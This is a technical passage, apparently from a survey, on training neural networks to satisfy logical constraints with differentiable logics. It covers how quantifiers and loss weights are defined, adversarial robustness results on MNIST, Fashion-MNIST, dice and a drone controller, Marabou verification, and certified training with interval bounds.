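In most of this work, "for all x" is an instruction to run an attack, not an operation of the logic. Ślusarz and colleagues tried to change this in the Logic of Differentiable Logics. For a quantifier with finitely many cases, such as "for every class", they join the cases with the logic's own "and" or "or". For a quantifier over real numbers or vectors, they take an expected value in a shrinking ball around the best or worst point. On their scale, where higher values mean "truer", the value of "for all x" is

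lim (γ → 0) of ∫ p(x) g(x) dx over the ball of radius γ around x_min

where g(x) is the truth value of the statement at x, p is the probability density of the inputs, and x_min is the point where g is lowest. "There exists" uses the highest point instead. The definition applies to every logic in the framework and allows quantifiers inside other quantifiers.

As printed, however, the limit is 0 whenever p and g are bounded, because the ball's volume shrinks to 0. Every such "for all" statement would then be true in DL2, where 0 means "true", and false in Gödel's logic, where 0 means "false". Dividing the integral by the probability of the ball gives what was evidently intended. If g is continuous and the inputs near x_min have positive density, the result is g(x_min), the lowest truth value, and the probability distribution has no further effect.

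Even with this correction, the two kinds of quantifier behave differently. Under DL2, ten classes that each miss a requirement by 0.01 have a total loss of 0.1, because "and" adds the losses. But if the loss is 0.01 throughout a continuous region, the "for all" over that region has a loss of only 0.01. Ślusarz and colleagues also point out that quantifiers and connectives generally do not commute. Suppose A has a loss of 0.2 at one input and 0 at another, while B has losses of 0 and 0.3 at the same inputs. If "for all" takes the largest loss, then "for all inputs, A and B" has a loss of 0.3, while "A for all inputs, and B for all inputs" has a loss of 0.5.

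| | DL2 | Gödel-style maximum |
|---|---|---|
| ∀x. (A ∧ B) | max(0.2, 0.3) = 0.3 | max(0.2, 0.3) = 0.3 |
| (∀x. A) ∧ (∀x. B) | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 | max(0.2, 0.3) = 0.3 |

The two formulas are equivalent in ordinary logic, but of the logics compared, only Gödel's gives them the same value. Someone training with DL2 has to choose between running one attack on the whole conjunction and running a separate attack on each part. Separate attacks can spread the training signal over several bad inputs but take more computation. The experiments in the same paper used random sampling instead, and the paper leaves the search for minima and maxima to future work.

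Capucci (2024), in *On Quantifiers for Quantitative Reasoning*, proposes quantifiers that are averages of a special kind. On a scale from 0 to ∞ where higher values mean "truer", "there exists" becomes a mean and "for all" a harmonic mean, which gives low values more influence. With a hardness p and losses on which lower is better, this corresponds to

for all x: (1/p) · log(average of e^(pL(x)))

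there exists x: −(1/p) · log(average of e^(−pL(x)))

As p grows, the first approaches the supremum and the second the infimum. As p approaches 0, both approach the ordinary average. The formulas resemble the smooth "and" and "or" of quantitative linear logic, but they take an average instead of a sum. If the loss is the same everywhere, both quantifiers return that loss, so checking more points does not raise the result.

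Because the formula averages over the region, "for all" can appear satisfied despite rare violations. Suppose the loss is 0.5 on one millionth of the region and −0.1 elsewhere. The formula returns a positive loss only when p exceeds about 27.5. More generally, if a share q of the region has a loss of M or more, the result can still fall below M by as much as log(1/q)/p. Raising p reduces this error when the average is computed exactly, but an estimate from 100 samples would still miss the violation in about 9,999 batches out of 10,000. The result also depends on the sampling distribution, since a violation that is rare under one distribution may be common under another.

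This leniency also breaks a basic rule of ordinary logic, that "for all x, Q(x)" implies Q at any particular x. With an average, the general statement can count as true while a particular case is false. Capucci and colleagues report that the 2024 paper had difficulty making such quantifiers behave as they do in ordinary logic, and they hope to overcome this with a version in which each variable has its own hardness. They describe the usual training objective as already mixing two such quantifiers, a hard one for the supremum over the region and a soft one for the average over the data.

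Until then, their adequacy theorem does not cover "for all" over a continuous region, so it cannot be used to judge whether the attack has tested the right inputs.

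## Adding the logical loss to the task loss

A network that returns the same scores for every image satisfies standard robustness perfectly, but on MNIST it would classify only about 10% of the digits correctly. Training on the logical loss alone can end in such a network, because nothing in the formula rewards a correct answer. Researchers therefore train on both losses at once. In their 2025 framework, Flinkow and colleagues use a weighted sum:

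minimise over w: the average over data points (x̂, y) of λ · L(f(x̂), y) + (1 − λ) · max { C(f(x)) : P(x) }

Here L is the task loss at the data point itself, C is the logical loss at the worst input an attack can find in the region, and λ lies between 0 and 1. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) gives the two losses separate weights, α = 1 and β = 0.2. Only the ratio of the weights affects where the minimum lies. The examples below use μ for this ratio, which is (1 − λ)/λ or β/α.

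### What the weight does

Suppose the network f(x) = ax + b is trained on two data points, with target outputs of 0 at x = −1 and 2 at x = 1. The mean squared error is (a − 1)² + (b − 1)², which is smallest at a = b = 1. Let the specification be standard robustness with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.2. The output changes by at most 0.5|a| within the ε-ball, so the specification requires |a| ≤ 0.4, and its DL2 loss is max(0.5|a| − 0.2, 0).

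At a = 0.8 and b = 0, the gradient of the task loss is (−0.4, −2) and the gradient of the logical loss is (0.5, 0). The two losses pull a in opposite directions, while only the task loss affects b. With μ = 0.5, the combined gradient is (−0.15, −2), so gradient descent increases a even though the specification is already violated. With μ = 1, the combined gradient is (0.1, −2), so a decreases.

The table shows the value of a at the minimum of the combined loss, for DL2 and for the signed loss 0.5|a| − 0.2.

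| μ | a with DL2 | a with the signed loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 4 or more | 0.4 | 0 |

If μ is too small, the minimum violates the specification under both losses. With DL2, any μ of at least 2.4 gives the best value the specification permits. The signed loss, however, keeps falling as the function gets flatter, even after the specification holds, and it produces the constant network when μ is at least 4.

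The value 2.4 applies only to this example. If another logic gave a tenth of the loss for the same violation, μ would have to be at least 24. An experiment that compares two logics at the same λ therefore partly compares two different effective weights on the logical loss.

### Comparing with the label or with the network's own output

The weights are also hard to interpret if the logical loss itself rewards accuracy. Some constraints require f(x) to stay within δ of the label y instead of f(x̂). Suppose δ = 0.1 and a network gives the correct class, whose label is 1, a score of 0.3 throughout the ball. The network is perfectly robust at this point because its output never changes, so a loss based on f(x̂) is 0, but a loss based on the label is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Casadio and colleagues object that β then controls accuracy as well as robustness, and recommend comparing f(x) with f(x̂).

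Using the label prevents a constant network from satisfying the constraint around images of different classes. But the task loss already penalizes such a network, and if the logical term does too, a better constraint score may only mean that the network makes fewer mistakes.

Casadio and colleagues add that strong classification robustness must use the label, because finding the network's own predicted class requires argmax. This seems too strict. A training program can compute the predicted class at x̂ once per step, treat it as a constant, and take gradients only through the scores at x.

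### Fixed weights

The simplest method is to choose μ before training and keep it fixed. Casadio and colleagues used weights of 1 and 0.2, and their networks lost little accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, the network trained without a constraint classified 88.2% of the test images correctly, and the networks trained for standard, strong classification and Lipschitz robustness classified 88.2%, 88.1% and 86.6% correctly. On the traffic signs, accuracy was 92.4% without a constraint and 93.3%, 91.9% and 93.1% with the three constraints, in the same order. However, the limits were lenient, with δ = 10 on scores between −100 and 100.

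Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against fixed weights for any non-negotiable requirement. Finding a good weight takes repeated training runs, seven in one of their examples, which requires half of a network's parameters to be zero. They also show that a suitable weight may not exist. Suppose x lies between 0 and π/2, the task loss is cos x, and the requirement is sin x ≤ 0.5. The best permitted point is x = π/6, where the task loss is 0.87. With weight μ, the sum cos x + μ sin x is concave, so its minimum is at one end of the interval. For μ < 1 it is at π/2, which violates the requirement, and for μ > 1 it is at 0, where the task loss is 1.

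This argument applies to signed losses such as those of quantitative linear logic. Ramirez and colleagues exempt methods that penalise only violations, such as DL2. With the loss max(sin x − 0.5, 0) and μ = 2, the sum is indeed lowest at x = π/6. But if gradient descent starts above x = 1.11, it moves to π/2 and stays there, with the requirement violated by 0.5.

### Balancing the gradients

Other methods adjust the weights during training. GradNorm, which Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, designed for networks that learn several tasks at once, sets a target for the size of each loss's weighted gradient:

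target for loss i = (average gradient norm) × rᵢ^α

To find rᵢ, GradNorm divides each loss by its value at the start of training, then divides that ratio by the average ratio across all the losses. A loss that has fallen more slowly than average has rᵢ above 1 and gets a larger gradient. If the task loss is down to 20% of its initial value and the logical loss to 60%, r is 0.5 for the task and 1.5 for the logic. With α = 1.5, the logical loss's target gradient is then about five times the task loss's. GradNorm gradually adjusts the loss weights to bring the gradients towards these targets, keeping the sum of the weights constant.

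Chen and colleagues tested GradNorm on two artificial tasks that differed mainly in scale, with outputs 100 times as large in one as in the other. With equal weights, the task with larger outputs prevented the network from learning the other, and GradNorm corrected this. The method is less suited to logical losses because it uses the ratio of each loss to its initial value. An untrained network may have a nearly constant output and therefore a robustness loss of 0, which makes the ratio undefined. Signed losses can also be negative.

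In their 2026 paper on quantitative linear logic, Flinkow and colleagues use a simpler rule, setting the weight of the logical loss so that the weighted logical gradient is always half as long as the task gradient. This puts all logics on the same scale without separate tuning, but it also gives the task loss priority. Even if the two gradients point in opposite directions, the logical gradient cancels only half of the task gradient. With plain gradient descent on the full dataset, every sufficiently small step therefore lowers the task loss.

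In the example with f(x) = ax + b, this rule leads back to a = b = 1, the same result as training on the task loss alone. Making the two gradients equally long would not help either. Once b reaches 1, they cancel exactly at every a between 0.4 and 1, so training can stop at any of these values, all of which violate the specification. A larger network usually has many weight settings with a low task loss, and the logical loss can steer training towards those that also satisfy the formula.

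Flinkow and colleagues' accuracy figures are consistent with this, but the guarantee is only approximate for their experiments because they train on small batches with an optimiser that rescales each step. Quantitative linear logic with hardness 5 lowered accuracy from 97.6% to 96.1% for classification robustness on MNIST, and from 87.4% to 85.2% for the requirement that keeps clothing and footwear apart.

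### Lagrange multipliers

Constrained optimisation replaces the question of how much the logical loss should count with the question of how large it may be. The aim is to minimise the task loss subject to C ≤ c, where C is now the average worst-case logical loss and c is a tolerance. The weight μ becomes a Lagrange multiplier, which training updates along with the network:

μ ← max(0, μ + η · (C − c))

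With a positive step size η, the multiplier grows while the logical loss exceeds the tolerance and shrinks while the loss is below it. In the example with the signed loss and c = 0, the multiplier settles at 2.4, where a = 0.4, and nobody has to know that value in advance.

Ramirez and colleagues compared this method with fixed weights on a classifier whose average probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values as fixed weights and as step sizes for the multiplier. None of the fixed weights came within one percentage point of the target, while 15 of the step sizes did. Accuracy was 84% with the multiplier and 74% with the fixed weight that came closest to the target. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable weight. The multiplier added about 5% to the training time, but this experiment used neither an attack nor a differentiable logic.

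The method can fail to converge on non-convex problems. Plain updates fail in the cosine example, where Ramirez and colleagues had to damp the changes in the multiplier to reach the right point. *Strong duality*, the property that solving for the best multiplier also solves the original problem, generally requires convexity. *Strong Duality Relations in Nonconvex Risk-Constrained Learning* (2023) describes duality as especially complicated for neural networks.

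*Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under certain assumptions, the value of the multiplier problem is close to the best achievable task loss, and one of its solutions nearly satisfies the constraints on new data. The theorem assumes a network class rich enough to approximate mixtures of its own functions, enough data, and at least one network that satisfies the constraints with some margin. For non-convex losses, it also requires conditions on the data distribution.

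The theorem guarantees that such a solution exists, but not that gradient descent will find it. It also concerns average losses, which can be small even when a few inputs have large violations. DL2 needs a positive tolerance c because its loss is never below 0. With c = 0, no network's loss could fall below the tolerance, so the multiplier could never shrink. However, a positive tolerance permits some violations.

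| Method | What the user chooses | What holds on a non-convex problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | λ or μ | training can settle where the formula is violated, and with a signed loss there may be no suitable weight |
| GradNorm | α | controls the size of the gradients but guarantees nothing about the formula |
| Matched gradient norms, logical gradient half as long | the factor of one half | small full-data steps lower the task loss, with no guarantee about the formula |
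| Lagrange multiplier | tolerance c and step size η | if training settles, the average logical loss is at most c, but it may not settle |

Even the last guarantee covers only the violations that the attack finds on the training data.

### Results on MNIST

Flinkow and colleagues tested their 2025 framework with GradNorm as the balancing method. On MNIST, they trained a small convolutional network, a type commonly used for images, to satisfy standard robustness with ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.05. Each run lasted 100 passes through the data. The table shows the results from whichever of the last ten passes had the highest product of the three percentages.

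| Training | Accuracy | Constraint accuracy | Constraint security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.30% | 85.64% | 0.49% |
| DL2 | 96.96% | 98.08% | 92.38% |
| Fuzzy logic | 87.48% | 99.28% | 93.04% |

The attack succeeded against the ordinary network around almost every image, and training with either logic raised security to over 92%. The formula is a single comparison without "and" or "or", so the logics differ only in how they turn that comparison into a number. Even so, accuracy was almost ten percentage points lower with fuzzy logic than with DL2, while security was less than one point higher.

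The security figures may be too high. In Flinkow and colleagues' 2026 experiments, DL2-trained networks had 100% security for strong classification robustness when the attack used DL2's loss, but only 62.7% when it used the loss from quantitative linear logic. The 2025 results also come from the same test set used to choose the best pass, which favours all three networks.

### Results for the drone controller

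The second experiment used the controller that should keep a gliding drone on the line y = −x. The network has hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. It receives six measurements and returns a position for the drone's centre of mass, between 0.181 and 0.193. Flinkow and colleagues trained it separately for each of four requirements:

1. Far above the line, the drone must pitch down: f(x) ≥ 0.187.
2. Near the line and at a suitable angle, the output must be intermediate: 0.184 ≤ f(x) ≤ 0.19.
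3. Just above the line, moving fast and pitching down quickly, the drone must pitch up: f(x) ≤ 0.187.
4. Near the line, the controller must satisfy Lipschitz robustness with L = 0.3.

The error in the table is the root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared difference from the desired output), in units of 0.0001. The ordinary network's error was 3.61.

| Requirement | Security, ordinary | Error, DL2 | Security, DL2 | Error, fuzzy | Security, fuzzy |
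|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.38% | 6.61 | 98.44% | 6.89 | 98.44% |
| 2 | 0% | 10.37 | 95.31% | 10.78 | 82.81% |
| 3 | 0% | 12.29 | 95.31% | 11.63 | 92.19% |
| 4 | 0% | 18.49 | 71.88% | 21.66 | 93.75% |

Security improved greatly for every requirement, but the error rose to between 1.8 and 6 times its original value. Neither DL2 nor fuzzy logic was consistently better. Every security figure is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests that each was measured on only 64 test inputs. The difference between the two logics on requirement 3 would then be two inputs.

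Requirement 2 gives a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance, because all four fuzzy logics should have the same loss there. An output cannot be both below 0.184 and above 0.19, so at least one of the two comparisons is always completely true, and every fuzzy "and" then returns the value of the other. The fuzzy figures in the table are for Gödel's logic, and the Łukasiewicz and product versions had the same security and almost the same error. Yager's logic had an error of 11.24 and a security of 85.94%, but the gap of three percentage points between it and the others is not evidence that any of the logics is better.

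The figures for requirement 4 do not quite fit the published description. If all outputs lie between 0.181 and 0.193, they differ by at most 0.012, so the Lipschitz condition holds for any inputs more than 0.04 apart. Random inputs from these regions are usually metres apart, yet the ordinary network failed on 42% of them. Either the experiment used rescaled values or the network's outputs were far outside their intended range.

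### Real conflict or failed optimisation

Flinkow and colleagues describe the loss of predictive performance as a known cost of this kind of training. The cost has several possible causes, and the line f(x) = ax + b shows how easily one can mistake one for another. No straight line fits both data points and satisfies the specification, so it looks as if the data and the specification conflict. But a network with two ReLUs does both:

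f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1) − max(0, 2x − 1)

It returns 0 for every x ≤ −0.5 and 2 for every x ≥ 0.5. It therefore fits both points exactly and is constant in both balls, which shows that the conflict came from the choice of network.

On MNIST, a network can satisfy the standard robustness formula without losing accuracy. Dividing every weight and bias in the ordinary network's last layer by the same large number shrinks all the scores in proportion, so the predictions stay the same and accuracy remains 99.30%. The changes in the scores shrink too. These changes are limited because valid images have pixel values between 0 and 1, so a large enough divisor brings them all below 0.05. The argument also works if the formula uses softmax probabilities, which all approach 10%. The lost accuracy therefore comes from the training.

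The rescaled network has a poor task loss, though. Its cross-entropy approaches log 10 ≈ 2.30, the value for a network that gives every digit the same probability. Cross-entropy is lower when the correct class has a large lead, while standard robustness with a fixed δ is easier to satisfy when leads are small. The two must conflict if images of different digits are within 0.6 of each other, because their balls then share a point and robustness allows each score to differ by at most 0.1 between the two images. Otherwise, a sufficiently flexible network could be both confident and robust. Reporting the average lead of the correct class would show whether a network became more secure only by becoming less confident.

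For the drone, a constant output of 0.187 satisfies all four requirements, so none of the remaining violations is due to a formula that is impossible to satisfy. The higher error is harder to explain, but for the first three requirements we can calculate how much of it is unavoidable. If the desired output at a data point is 0.184 and the requirement sets a minimum of 0.187, any controller that complies is off by at least 0.003 there. Combining these distances over the test set gives the lowest error any complying controller could have. If the trained network's error is close to this minimum, the data and the specification conflict. If it is much higher, the problem is in the network or the training. Flinkow and colleagues do not report this minimum. Part of the higher error may also come from their input boxes, since those for requirement 1 include positions below the line.

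Ramirez and colleagues note that a Lagrange multiplier that never stops growing often means the network cannot satisfy the constraint. But *Sufficiently Accurate Model Learning for Planning* (2021) shows a training run in which the multiplier grew while the constraint was violated. Such growth can raise the task loss until the constraint holds again, so growth over a limited period is weak evidence of a real conflict.

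Too little data can also produce an apparent trade-off. Casadio and colleagues cite a study in which the drop in accuracy from adversarial training disappeared as the training set grew. If training accuracy stays high and only test accuracy falls, the network has fit both the labels and the logical loss on the training examples, so more data may help more than a different weight.

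## Whether the trained network provably satisfies the formula

Constraint security is an upper bound on the share of data points around which a property holds, and verified satisfaction is a lower bound. In experiments with logical losses, the two bounds are often far apart.

### Networks that survive the attack but fail verification

In *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024) added a verification experiment to an earlier comparison of DL2 and fuzzy logics. Their poster of the same name gives the results for MNIST. They trained the networks for strong classification robustness with ε = 0.4, which requires the score of the correct class to stay above a threshold throughout the ε-ball around each input. They then used Marabou to check 500 random test images at the training radius and two smaller ones, with a limit of 30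 seconds per image.

| Training | Accuracy | Security | Verified, ε = 0.2 | Verified, ε = 0.3 | Verified, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.50% | 79.68% | 0.68% | 0% | 0% |
| DL2 | 93.07% | 100% | 92.98% | 55.29% | 20.51% |
| Fuzzy logic | 94.87% | 100% | 92.70% | 52.16% | 9.22% |

The attack found no violation in either network trained with a logic, but Marabou could prove the property at ε = 0.4 for only a minority of images. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan present the same figures in *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine Learning via Differentiable Logics* and conclude that the guarantees fall well short of the satisfaction reported during training.

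The verified rates overstate the share of images for which the property was proved, because they leave out some images. DL2's 20.51% is 73 out of 356, and the other 144 of the 500 images are probably the ones on which Marabou timed out. If so, Marabou proved the property for 14.6% of all 500 images, refuted it for 56.6% and left 28.8% undecided. For fuzzy logic, the corresponding figures are 5.4%, 53.2% and 41.4%. The true rate could therefore be from 14.6% to 43.4% for DL2 and from 5.4% to 46.8% for fuzzy logic, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two is better.

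The ordinary network has no missing images at ε = 0.4, so Marabou apparently found a violation around each of the 500 images. The attack had found none for about four in five of them.

Networks trained with either logic satisfy the property much more often at half the training radius, where Marabou proved it for more than 70% of all 500 images. Training for a larger ball than the one to be verified leaves a safety margin, although in this experiment it also lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points.

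### Quantitative linear logic on MNIST

In May 2026, Flinkow and colleagues compared quantitative linear logic (QLL) with DL2, the temporal-logic measure and four fuzzy logics on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and 340 photographs of dice. They used the same training settings for every logic and trained every network five times with different random seeds. Marabou again had 30 seconds per query. The verified rates on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, averaged over the five runs, are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests that each run's verification used 100 images.

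The table shows classification robustness results on MNIST at ε = 0.2. QLL and the temporal-logic measure use a hardness of 5. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across the five runs.

| Training | Security, attack with the network's own training loss | Security, attack with the QLL loss | Verified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DL2 | 70.4% | 23.1% | 10.4 ± 21.6% | 26.4% |
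| Gödel | 94.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Łukasiewicz | 92.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Product | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Yager | 93.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Temporal-logic measure | 68.5% | 8.2% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| QLL | 67.7% | 67.8% | 46.0 ± 23.2% | 30.0% |

The two security columns refer to the same networks and differ only in the attack. A network trained with Gödel's logic looks 94.7% secure when the attack uses Gödel's loss and 0.3% secure when it uses the QLL loss. The verifier confirms the lower figure. A security score measured with the training loss may therefore reflect how badly that loss guides an attack.

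Flinkow and colleagues report that the gap between security and verified satisfaction is consistently smaller with QLL. This holds when each network is attacked with the loss from its own training logic, where the gap is 22 points for QLL and at least 60 for every other logic. When every attack uses the QLL loss, the gap is still 22 points for QLL but falls to 13 for DL2 and less than 1 for the fuzzy logics. Most of the benefit therefore comes from attacking with QLL, which is possible whatever logic the network was trained with.

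Networks trained with QLL were still the most provable, and the timeouts cannot explain their lead over networks trained with DL2. On average, the property holds for between 46.0% and about 68% of images after training with QLL, and between 10.4% and about 23% after training with DL2. These ranges don't overlap, so a longer time limit probably wouldn't reverse the order.

The variation between runs is a bigger concern. DL2's mean is 10.4 and its standard deviation is 21.6. Since none of the five results can be negative, one must be about 49 and the other four must add up to about 3. DL2 failed almost completely in four runs and did slightly better than QLL's average in the other. The difference between the two means is about 2.5 times its standard error, which, with five runs each, is moderate evidence of a real difference.

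At ε = 0.1, half the training radius, QLL's result is higher and varies much less, at 88.2 ± 2.7%, compared with 38.6 ± 40.9% for DL2 and 1.4 ± 2.6% for the temporal-logic measure. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.2, Marabou verified 23.2 ± 9.6% with QLL and 0% with either DL2 or the temporal-logic measure.

The experiment lacks an important comparison with ordinary adversarial training, which is close to training with the QLL loss for classification robustness. The baseline used no adversarial training. A network trained with PGD and cross-entropy might match the 46%, in which case the logic would explain little of the improvement on this property.

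### Clothing and footwear

The clothing and footwear results are more informative because adversarial training on the label has no direct counterpart for a requirement about groups of classes. For an image of clothing, the correct class must score higher than every footwear class. For an image of footwear, it must score higher than every clothing class. Training and verification both used ε = 0.1.

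Flinkow and colleagues give a headline figure of 97.4 ± 2.7% for QLL, compared with 31.0 ± 19.0% for DL2 and at most 28.4 ± 16.9% for the temporal-logic measure. The appendix gives the same means, but the spread is 2.5 instead of 2.7 for QLL and 16.0 instead of 16.9 for the temporal-logic measure. The 97.4% is the best of four results with different hardness.

| Hardness | QLL | Temporal-logic measure |
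|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4 ± 2.5% | 28.4 ± 16.0% |
| 2 | 90.4 ± 12.6% | 27.2 ± 15.0% |
| 5 | 87.2 ± 12.3% | 25.8 ± 11.9% |
| 10 | 88.0 ± 11.4% | 26.6 ± 11.7% |

The paper's main table uses a hardness of 5 and so reports 87.2%. Choosing the best hardness after seeing the test results inflates that figure, but QLL leads by a wide margin at every setting. At a hardness of 5, its advantage over DL2 is more than five times the standard error of the difference. QLL loses some accuracy, scoring 85.2% compared with 86.9% for DL2.

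The ordinary network has a verified rate of 19.0 ± 0.0%, the same in all five runs. The formula may explain this, because it counts five classes as clothing and three as footwear but leaves out trousers and bags. It requires nothing of images in those two classes, so every network passes on them. About a fifth of Fashion-MNIST belongs to these classes. If 19 of the 100 test images did, an ordinary network that failed on every other image would score exactly 19%. Leaving those 19 images out would then lower DL2's rate from 31.0% to about 15% and QLL's from 87.2% to about 84%.

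### Dice and thresholds

Each photograph in the dice dataset shows three faces of a die. One specification forbids the network from predicting two opposite faces together. A stricter one requires exactly one face from each opposite pair, which permits only the eight combinations of faces that meet at a corner. Training and verification both used ε = 4/255, about 0.016.

| Training | Not both faces: verified | Exactly one face: verified |
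|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.4 ± 12.1% | 6.2 ± 6.2% |
| DL2 | 13.5 ± 16.2% | 3.2 ± 3.0% |
| Gödel | 12.4 ± 12.1% | 2.9 ± 4.2% |
| Temporal-logic measure, hardness 5 | 73.5 ± 19.0% | 10.6 ± 9.1% |
| QLL, hardness 5 | 69.7 ± 17.4% | 14.7 ± 10.3% |

On the weaker requirement, the temporal-logic measure did slightly better than QLL at this hardness. QLL reached 82.9 ± 7.2% at a hardness of 2, and the temporal-logic measure reached 82.4 ± 18.9% at a hardness of 1. These differences are far smaller than the spreads, so the results don't support the paper's statement that QLL had substantially higher verified rates on every constraint. The figures for the Gödel loss exactly match those for the ordinary network, including the accuracy of 83.8 ± 4.7%, which suggests that this loss hardly changed the network. Its all-or-nothing negation has no usable gradient, which would explain the match.

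The "exactly one" requirement remains largely unsolved. The best average is 14.7%, or ten of the 68 test images, and its lead over the ordinary network could easily be chance. The number of runs is also in doubt for the product and Yager fuzzy logics. Their printed average is 3.4%, but the closest averages that five runs on 68 images can give are 3.2% and 3.5%.

An earlier result on dice looked much better. In the poster *Property-driven Machine Learning with Differentiable Logics*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2025) tested the "not both" requirement at ε = 16/255, four times the later radius. They used their own smooth logic, whose comparison never becomes completely flat and whose minimum and maximum are also smooth. For the network trained with this logic, Marabou verified all 66 images for which the poster gives a result, out of 69 in the test set. It verified none for DL2, Gödel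 or product logic. The poster gives one figure per logic, with no spread, so the perfect score may not be typical. The two experiments also differ in more than the logic, since the ordinary network's accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 83.8% in 2026.

For strong classification robustness, QLL and the temporal-logic measure both reached 93.4 ± 9.4% on MNIST and 99.0 ± 1.0% on Fashion-MNIST. Their results are identical because both logics give a single comparison the same loss. DL2 reached 24.2% on MNIST and 15.2% on Fashion-MNIST.

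The Fashion-MNIST result also shows that this property does not guarantee correct classification. The networks classified only 86.7% of the test images correctly, yet Marabou proved the property for 99%. For roughly one image in eight, it therefore proved the property even though the network mislabels the original image. This is possible because the threshold of 0.6 applies only to the raw score of the correct class, and another class can score higher.

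### Training on proven bounds

All of these networks were trained on the worst inputs an attack could find. Certified training instead minimizes a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss. If the bound is low enough, the property holds for every input in the region, including those an attack would miss.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron. As *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) explains, an affine layer Wx + b handles positive and negative weights separately. Let W⁺ contain the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. If the inputs lie between l and u, the outputs lie between

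W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b

A ReLU never decreases when its input rises, so applying it to the bounds on its input gives valid bounds on its output. For the two-input network max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1) and the box of radius 0.1 around (0.5, 0.4), the lower bound is 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.5 + 1 = 0.3 and the upper bound is 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.3 + 1 = 1.3. With a desired output of 1, the squared error is at most 0.49, the same value PGD found. The bounds consist of sums, products and maxima, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to improve them.

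For classifiers, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes how to bound the lead of the correct class over each other class. Let z_k be a proven lower bound on its lead over class k. The worst-case cross-entropy is then at most

log(1 + Σ e^(−z_k)), with k running over the other classes

If every z_k is above 0, the predicted class cannot change anywhere in the ball.

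In deeper networks, the bounds are usually loose, and training on them can change a network that already satisfies the formula. In the background section's example, two neurons both carried the value x, between 0 and 1, and the output was their difference, which can be written as ux − vx with u = v = 1. This output is always 0, so it meets a requirement to stay at or below 0.5, but interval bounds give an upper bound of u = 1. Gradient descent lowers u to 0.5, where the proof succeeds, but the output is then −0.5x instead of 0. Certified training thus favours networks that are easy to bound, which can reduce accuracy on the task.

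On the plain ball, certified training can reach far higher proof rates than the logical losses above. The MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues examined in 2020 had provably robust classifications at ε = 0.4 for 87% of test images. DL2 training gave proofs of a threshold property at the same radius for 14.6% of all images checked. The comparison is rough because the properties, networks and verifiers all differ, and a figure from 2020 doesn't show what current methods can achieve.

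### Why "or" is harder to certify than "and"

Bounds on the losses of individual comparisons can be combined into a bound for the whole formula, because DL2's sum and product, the minimum and maximum, and QLL's smooth connectives never decrease when the loss of one part rises. For example, if the losses of A and B are at most 0.2 and 0.1 throughout a region, DL2's loss for "A ∧ B", which is their sum, is at most 0.3 there. Training can minimise this bound instead of the attack's result.

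The temporal-logic measure breaks this rule. In the property 2 example, raising the margin for "weak left" from 0.20 to 0.21 lowered the loss. So if the true margin is 0.20 and its proven upper bound is 0.21, the formula returns a value below the true loss, which is not an upper bound. QLL gives a valid bound, but because its smooth "or" is lenient, a value of 0 does not prove a disjunction of n parts. The proven bound must be at or below −(log n)/p.

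Even with exact bounds on every part, "and" and "or" behave differently. Let a(x) and b(x) be the signed losses of two statements, with the maximum for "and" and the minimum for "or". Over any region,

max over x of max(a, b) = max(max a, max b)

max over x of min(a, b) ≤ min(max a, max b)

Because of the equality, bounding each part of an "and" separately loses no precision. For "or", the right-hand side can be much larger than the left, because it is at most 0 only if a single alternative holds throughout the region.

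Suppose an output y ranges over [−1, 1], and the formula is "y ≥ 0 or y ≤ 0", which is always true. Its two parts have the losses −y and y, and each can be as high as 1. The smaller of the two bounds is therefore 1, and the proof fails. Property 2 of the ACAS Xu networks has the same difficulty. Its region includes every direction the intruder can come from, and the action that scores higher than "clear of conflict" may be a left turn in some parts of the region and a right turn in others.

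Splitting the region can help. The output is never positive on [−1, 0] and never negative on [0, 1], so each half has a proof. But if y crosses zero at an input of 1/3, a verifier that repeatedly halves the input range never puts a boundary exactly there, so one small box always contains outputs of both signs. Adding tolerance, as in "y ≥ −0.1 or y ≤ 0.1", solves this, because any box on which y varies by at most 0.2 then has a proof. The number of boxes can still be enormous. Cutting each of five inputs into ten pieces gives 100,000 boxes, and doing the same for 784 pixels gives 10⁷⁸⁴.

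Another remedy is to keep track of how the parts of the formula depend on each other. The loss of the disjunction is the smaller of −y and y, which equals −y − max(−2y, 0). For any number z, max(z, 0) is at least z/2. Putting z = −2y gives

loss ≤ −y − (−y) = 0

which proves the formula on the whole interval without splitting. Methods based on linear relaxation use inequalities of this kind, replacing each ReLU with straight-line bounds instead of a fixed interval. *TorchLean* (2026), a system for reasoning about neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, implements such relaxations. It also describes β-CROWN, which combines them with splitting.

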